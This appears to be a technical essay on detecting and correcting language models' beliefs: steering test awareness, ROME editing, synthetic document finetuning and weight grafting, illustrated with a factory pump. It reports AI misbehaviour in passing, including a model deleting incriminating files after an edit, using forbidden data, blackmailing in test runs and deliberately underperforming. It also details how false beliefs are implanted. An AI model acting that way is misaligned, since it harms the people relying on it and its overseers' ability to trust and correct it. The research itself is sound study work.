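These edits were very large. At *α* = −1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation vector, whereas Anthropic found that Opus 4.5's output became strange when the added vector exceeded about 0.25 of the average length. A strong enough push towards any concept may just make a model write about that concept, as Lindsey found when he injected concepts into Claude. Heidari and colleagues scored the replies for signs of awareness but did not measure whether the models became more honest or more cautious. Their experiment shows that the direction can make a model talk about tests, but not that it changes what the model believes.

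Anthropic tried a different kind of strengthening on Sonnet 4.5, using the scores, or logits, that a model gives to every possible next token:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{new}} - \text{logits}_{\text{old}})$$

If Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 2, Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, and *α* is 1, the amplified score is 4. The amplified model labeled the honeypots as tests more often, and often earlier in its reply. It also became blunter with users who got facts wrong, because the method amplifies every difference between the two models, not only the one the tester is studying.

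### When an edit changes more than one thing

The vectors in the suppression experiments may have the same fault in a less visible form. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" makes Sonnet 4.5 more likely to output "fake", "suspicious" and also "fraud". Suppressing it could therefore make the model less alert to fraud, and so behave worse in a scenario about falsified records, whether or not it believes the scenario is a test. Comparison with random features can't rule this out, because it controls for the general effect of disturbing the model but not for a second meaning in the same vector. Anthropic considers such a mix of meanings unlikely, because the features don't seem to encode ethics and the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't exclude the possibility.

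One of the edited runs is hard to interpret. Unedited, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. After Anthropic suppressed the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussion. It may have stopped suspecting a test that it had previously recognized without saying so. But Anthropic notes that misbehaving models usually reason about such a step, so the edit may instead have damaged the model's reasoning or made it take every available action. In another run, the edited model used data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy, so in that run the edit had not removed its knowledge of the rule.

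Even if an edit changes only the model's belief about being tested, that belief can affect its behavior in several ways. The model might behave well to impress the testers. Anthropic points out that recognizing a test might also remind the model of its principles, with no deception involved. Or writing "this is a test" might itself affect its behavior, in which case an unspoken belief would matter much less. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, says that asking "is this a test?" may be one of the ways Opus 4.6 recognizes an attempt at misuse. If so, the model would also ask this with real users, and suppressing the question in a test would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

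Developers could narrow this down by applying the same edit to tasks that the model already believes are real. The edit has little belief in a test to remove there, so if the model's behavior gets worse by the same amount, the vector must encode something else.

An edit can also have almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Editing its activations with their probes recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25 per cent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22 per cent, so a partial recovery is weak evidence of which belief the edit changed. Nguyen and colleagues think Llama was not using its representation of being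 tested to decide how to answer, which makes sense since it had been told to do badly.

### Comparison with a hardware mode

When the Remote Agent team simulated a stuck camera switch, they knew the switch's true state and could compare it with a single entry that read "stuck on". People who test language models usually know the truth just as well, since they wrote the scenario, but they have no such entry to compare it with. Anthropic's 14 vectors for Sonnet 4.5 had labels ranging from "fictional content and entities" to "living in a simulation or dream", and nobody has shown that any of them is the value the model uses. The vectors also mix together at least three things that an engineer writing a Livingstone model of the July tests would have represented as separate variables: whether the network was isolated, whether the target was simulated, and whether the target was in scope.

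Like Livingstone's unknown mode, "this is all part of the simulation" fits almost any observation, because a good simulation looks real. But engineers had kept the unknown mode improbable, while the prompt had made a simulation the most likely explanation from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to being in a simulation, then sees something 20 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, that probability should fall only to 83 per cent, but a second, independent observation of the same strength should lower it to 20 per cent. Mythos 5's first conclusion was not absurd, given what Anthropic had told it. Its larger failure was to fit each later observation to that conclusion instead of counting it as evidence.

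In July, though, the testers were wrong too. Both companies believed the machines were isolated, while Opus 4.7 had written in four runs that the system it had reached was real. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Such a monitor would need to flag any disagreement between the model and the testers about whether a system is real, including cases where the model is right.

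## Correcting what a language model takes to be true

When a model is wrong about the world and its operator knows better, the operator needs a way to change what the model takes to be true. On Deep Space 1, one message could replace Livingstone's estimate of a device, but a language model has no entry that such a message could replace.

Suppose a language model runs a factory's cooling system by reading logs and sending commands. Its operator learns that backup pump 2, one of two backups, has a cracked seal, and wants the model to believe that "backup pump 2 is out of service". The model needs to use this fact, not just repeat it when asked. If the main pump fails, it should start backup pump 1. It should also count only one available backup pump, and refuse to take pump 1 offline for cleaning.

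The operator could put the sentence in the prompt and delete it once the pump is repaired. Software could also change the model's activations whenever the pump's name comes up. Editing the weights would last longer, because the model could then use the new fact without being given it each time. The operator could also train the model further on documents that assert the fact.

### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

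Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method of editing weights called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. To find where a model recalls a fact, they used a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
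3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation vector to its recorded value, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. The feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, seemed to account for most of this effect. Restoring one module's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens.

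Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward modules in the middle layers work like a lookup table. The subject's name produces a vector *k*, called the key. The module's weight matrix *W* turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which contains the information retrieved about the subject.

To edit the pump's status, ROME would first average the keys from about 50 short texts that end in "backup pump 2" to get *k\**. It would then search for a value, *v\**, that replaces the module's output and makes the model complete "Backup pump 2 is" with "out of service". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Backup pump 2 is a", so that the model still treats the pump as a pump.

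An operator could stop there and use an activation edit, with software inserting *v\** every time the model runs. The edit would work only where the pump's name appears, so an agent asked how many backup pumps it could start might never trigger it. The edit might also change the agent's answers without changing its actions. Edits to Othello-GPT's board did change its moves, but after an edit led the Claude model to describe a Spanish passage as French, the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

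ROME makes the change permanent by writing the new pair into the weights:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues estimated the matrix *C* from Wikipedia text to summarize the keys that the module usually receives. The new matrix returns exactly *v\** for *k\** and changes the values for the usual keys as little as possible.

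For example, suppose that *W* returns every key unchanged, that *C* has no effect, and that the key (1, 1) should now return (3, 1). The update adds the sum of a key's two numbers to the first number of its value. The key (1, 1) then returns (3, 1), and (1, −1) still returns (1, −1) because its numbers add up to zero, but (1, 0) now returns (2, 0). The update also changes the values of other keys that resemble the edited one, and the key for "backup pump 1" probably closely resembles the key for "backup pump 2".

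Meng and colleagues measured this kind of spillover with 7,500 false statements. After ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, the correct answer remained more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit. When they instead gave one layer ordinary further training, this fell to 40.4 per cent.

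However, ROME's edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edited agent might report that backup pump 2 was out of service, then leave it off a list of broken equipment. An edited model may also invent details to go with the new fact. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister.

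The edits worked best near the layers that causal tracing had picked out, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that those layers store the facts. But a strong enough new value might override an old fact stored elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that causal tracing was practically no help in choosing which layer to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the old fact is gone.

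### When the consequences don't follow

When beliefs are stored as named variables, an engineer can write a rule that recalculates the number of available pumps whenever a pump's status changes. A neural network is not guaranteed to update related facts when one fact is edited. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by editing facts about people, places and organizations. They used only edits that the model could repeat after the edit, and only test questions that it could answer before.

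This table applies four of their tests to the pump. The scores are for ROME on GPT-2 and come from the original questions.

| What the test checks | Pump example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The list of broken equipment includes backup pump 2 | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new value | The rules for out-of-service equipment apply to backup pump 2 | 37.9% |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | The pump beside the east tank is out of service | 37.7% |
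| Facts that should stay the same | Backup pump 2 still has the same manufacturer | 37.6% |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying because it measures damage to facts about the subject that the edit should not have changed. The models did much better when the question used another name for the subject, answering at least 86.8 per cent correctly in every setting. An agent would therefore probably also apply the edit to "BP-2" if it already treated that as a name for the pump.

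Consequences were hardest to update for popular subjects. On another model, GPT-J, ROME's score for logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. The consequences of an edit about a pump that appears throughout a plant's procedures might be hard to update for the same reason.

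When an edit failed, the model usually didn't go back to the old fact. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of them, declined to answer in 45 per cent, and gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. An operator can plan for an agent that still believes pump 2 is available, but an agent with confused beliefs about the pump is much less predictable.

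Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Cohen and colleagues added a sentence beginning "Imagine that" and outscored ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA and more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. When the new fact is in the prompt, a model can combine it with whatever else the question requires.

These models are now old, but newer editing methods have not solved the problem. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which they considered state of the art, on Llama 3.3 70B. It often implanted one part or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. AlphaEdit links a subject to an object within a short sentence, so they had to split each account into many edits. If a sentence gave too little context, the model didn't connect it with the others, and if it gave too much, AlphaEdit linked the surrounding words instead of the subject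 and object. Making more edits per claim didn't consistently help.

Researchers were still working on ripple effects in 2026. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites one method that spreads an edit along logical rules and another that tries to predict ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are.

### Training on documents that assert the fact

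Slocum and colleagues also tested synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. A language model first writes several paragraphs describing a world where the new fact is true. For the pump, this might cover when the seal cracked, who found the damage, and how the plant is coping. The language model then writes thousands of varied documents set in that world, which might include shift reports, purchase orders and emails. The operator's model learns to predict the text of these documents, much as it learned from ordinary text in its original training.

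For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 with the model they used most, though belief typically emerged with only 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the description, the model answered direct questions about the fact almost as well but was much worse at applying it elsewhere. Similarly, an agent trained on 40,000 versions of "backup pump 2 is out of service" might be able to repeat the sentence but still try to start the pump.

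The realism of the documents mattered surprisingly little. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, and the models still came to believe all but the most implausible facts. However, when the training conversations instructed the model to pretend that a fact was true, it did not believe the fact once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues think this kind of training changes how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

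### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts, using 24 false facts. These ranged from plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to claims as implausible as gravity following an inverse cube law. They tested whether a model would use a false fact in other tasks, keep it when challenged, and represent it internally the way it represents facts it learned normally.

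To test the first of these, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but the request didn't mention it. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Its tasks included writing software for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and SDF both led models to use most of the implanted facts in tasks like these, but AlphaEdit did not. In one example about financial markets, the AlphaEdit model gave sensible general advice without using the implanted theory.

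In the pump example, the equivalent would be to ask the agent for next week's maintenance schedule. If the agent believed pump 2 was out of service, it should keep pump 1 running without being told why.

Prompting did much worse when the model was challenged. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked models to find errors in text that supported the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained with SDF usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince the second model by citing details from the synthetic documents.

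These prompts had to overcome facts the model had already learned, whereas an agent has no prior reason to think pump 2 is working. A sentence in the prompt about the pump would therefore probably hold up better than one about gravity.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. They acknowledge that nobody has trained these models to use reasoning to question their own beliefs, so future models may do better.

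The most implausible facts were the least stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In the bakery and gravity examples, an operator who asked only one kind of question could easily misjudge what the model believed.

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on unrelated questions to examine the models' internal representations. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. An operator relying on this probe would have thought that both methods had worked equally well, even though the prompted models often gave up the implanted fact when challenged.

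They then looked for a direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. This time they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not altered. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe identified most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones from SDF, including all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

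Even when the probe succeeded, it may have been detecting traces of the training text, so the model didn't necessarily disbelieve the fact. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and part of the probe's direction responded to how normal a statement seemed.

A statement about a pump is plausible and recent, so it should be among the easiest facts to implant with SDF. But training also made models bring up the implanted fact when it was barely relevant. One model, trained to believe that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had done well in trials, mentioned the drug in advice on writing a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing in web pages and putting a short tag at the start of each document reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

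### Grafting a belief onto a later model

SDF can also damage beliefs unrelated to the documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that models trained on documents about invented companies and people became more likely to treat other invented things as real. They call this reality drift. After the training, the average probability one model gave to the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3 to 53 per cent. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

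They measured such beliefs in two ways. The first gives the model a prompt like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and divides the probability of "real" by the combined probability of the two answers, averaged over several wordings. The second applies linear truth probes, trained on unrelated statements, to statements that something exists. A successful correction should raise the score for the subject of the documents and keep the scores of other real things well above those of invented ones.

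They also tested whether the model's preferences remained consistent. From many choices between pairs of items, they estimated the probability *P(x ≻ y)* that the model prefers *x* to *y*, and calculated

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lvert 2P(x \succ y) - 1 \rvert\,\right]$$

This measure is 0 if the model chooses at random and 1 if it always prefers the same item in each pair. Training may legitimately change what a model prefers, but a large drop in this measure suggests that training has damaged the model.

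Nutter and colleagues blame the damage on applying SDF to a finished assistant, as researchers usually do. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text, then turn it into an assistant with further training, called post-training. Training the base model on the SDF documents would be closer to how a model normally acquires facts, but the developers would then have to repeat the expensive post-training to see the result.

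Grafting avoids that expense. Nutter and colleagues train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add the same change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta_{\text{documents}}$$

Each *θ* is a full set of weights, and *Δ* is the change the base model learned. In one experiment, five false facts were implanted in Qwen3-14B. All scores below are out of 100.

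| Model | Belief in the false facts | General ability | Gap between real and made-up things | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Assistant trained on the documents | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, at an earlier point in training | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting implanted the false facts slightly less strongly than ordinary training but did far less damage. The third row is the fairest comparison, because both methods implanted the facts about equally strongly there. Stopping ordinary training early did not prevent the damage.

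A grafted belief may influence behaviour less than a directly trained one, however. In other experiments, the documents described AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting animal welfare. On Llama 3.3 70B, the grafted models were slightly more certain than the directly trained ones that the invented subjects of the documents existed, at 97.8 against 94.8 per cent. But they scored only 42.5 out of 100 for showing the habits, against 74.6 for the directly trained models and 27.2 for the original assistant. After further training on conversations, the difference in behaviour between the grafted and directly trained models shrank to 2.1 points. This isn't a clean case of a model failing to act on a belief, because a model can believe that a company exists without adopting a habit described in its documents. Still, an operator can't use the belief score to predict behaviour.

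Grafting also only approximates the slower method. Nutter and colleagues trained one base model on the documents and then gave it a small post-training of their own. Its belief in made-up things was only 5 percentage points higher than in a comparison model without the documents. The grafted version gave made-up things an average probability of 50 per cent of being real, against 61 per cent for the version trained directly. But grafting preserved much more of the model's ability at school mathematics, with a score of 65 per cent against 3 per cent.

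Operators may benefit most from being able to reuse the same graft on later versions of a model. Nutter and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-32B, whose developers have released checkpoints from several stages of post-training. A change learned before post-training could be added at every later stage with little damage. Changes learned at later stages did much more harm, even to the checkpoint they were trained on.

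An operator should still repeat the tests after each update, because post-training can weaken what a model learned earlier. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it on documents about good values. According to the developers, the model never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario before post-training. After the first stage, it did so in 31.5 per cent of runs. Adding the change from the document training to a comparison model that had already been through that stage produced a rate of 1.2 per cent.

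A factory might need dozens of corrections at once, and Nutter and colleagues leave open whether several grafts can be combined. A graft is also hardly justified for a temporary condition, such as a pump being out of service until next week.

### When the evidence contradicts the correction

When an operator changed Livingstone's estimate, the program that issued commands used the changed estimate, and new readings could lead Livingstone to reverse the change if it was mistaken. A language model, by contrast, may repeat a correction without acting on it, as models edited with AlphaEdit often did, or keep acting on a correction after new evidence contradicts it.

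Suppose a technician repairs backup pump 2, but the agent has been trained on documents that describe it as broken. The technician tells the agent that the pump passed a pressure test this morning. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models facts that contradicted an implanted belief, the models generally kept the belief, often remarking vaguely that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". They also kept many false beliefs in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The agent might therefore leave the working pump off while the plant overheats.

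A language model would probably respond better if it found the test result itself. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models became much less likely to defend the implanted fact. This doesn't show that they weighed the evidence well, because a false account from the search swayed the original model, which had learned the truth in training, to a similar extent.

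An outdated maintenance log could therefore undo a correct override as easily as a new log could undo a mistaken one. An agent's operator can warn it in the prompt that the log is out of date, much as Livingstone's operators could mark a faulty sensor as unknown. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, however, claims in a system prompt influenced models less than the same claims in search results. For backup pump 2, the safest course is probably to correct both the prompt and the log that the agent reads, then simulate a main pump failure and see which backup the agent starts.
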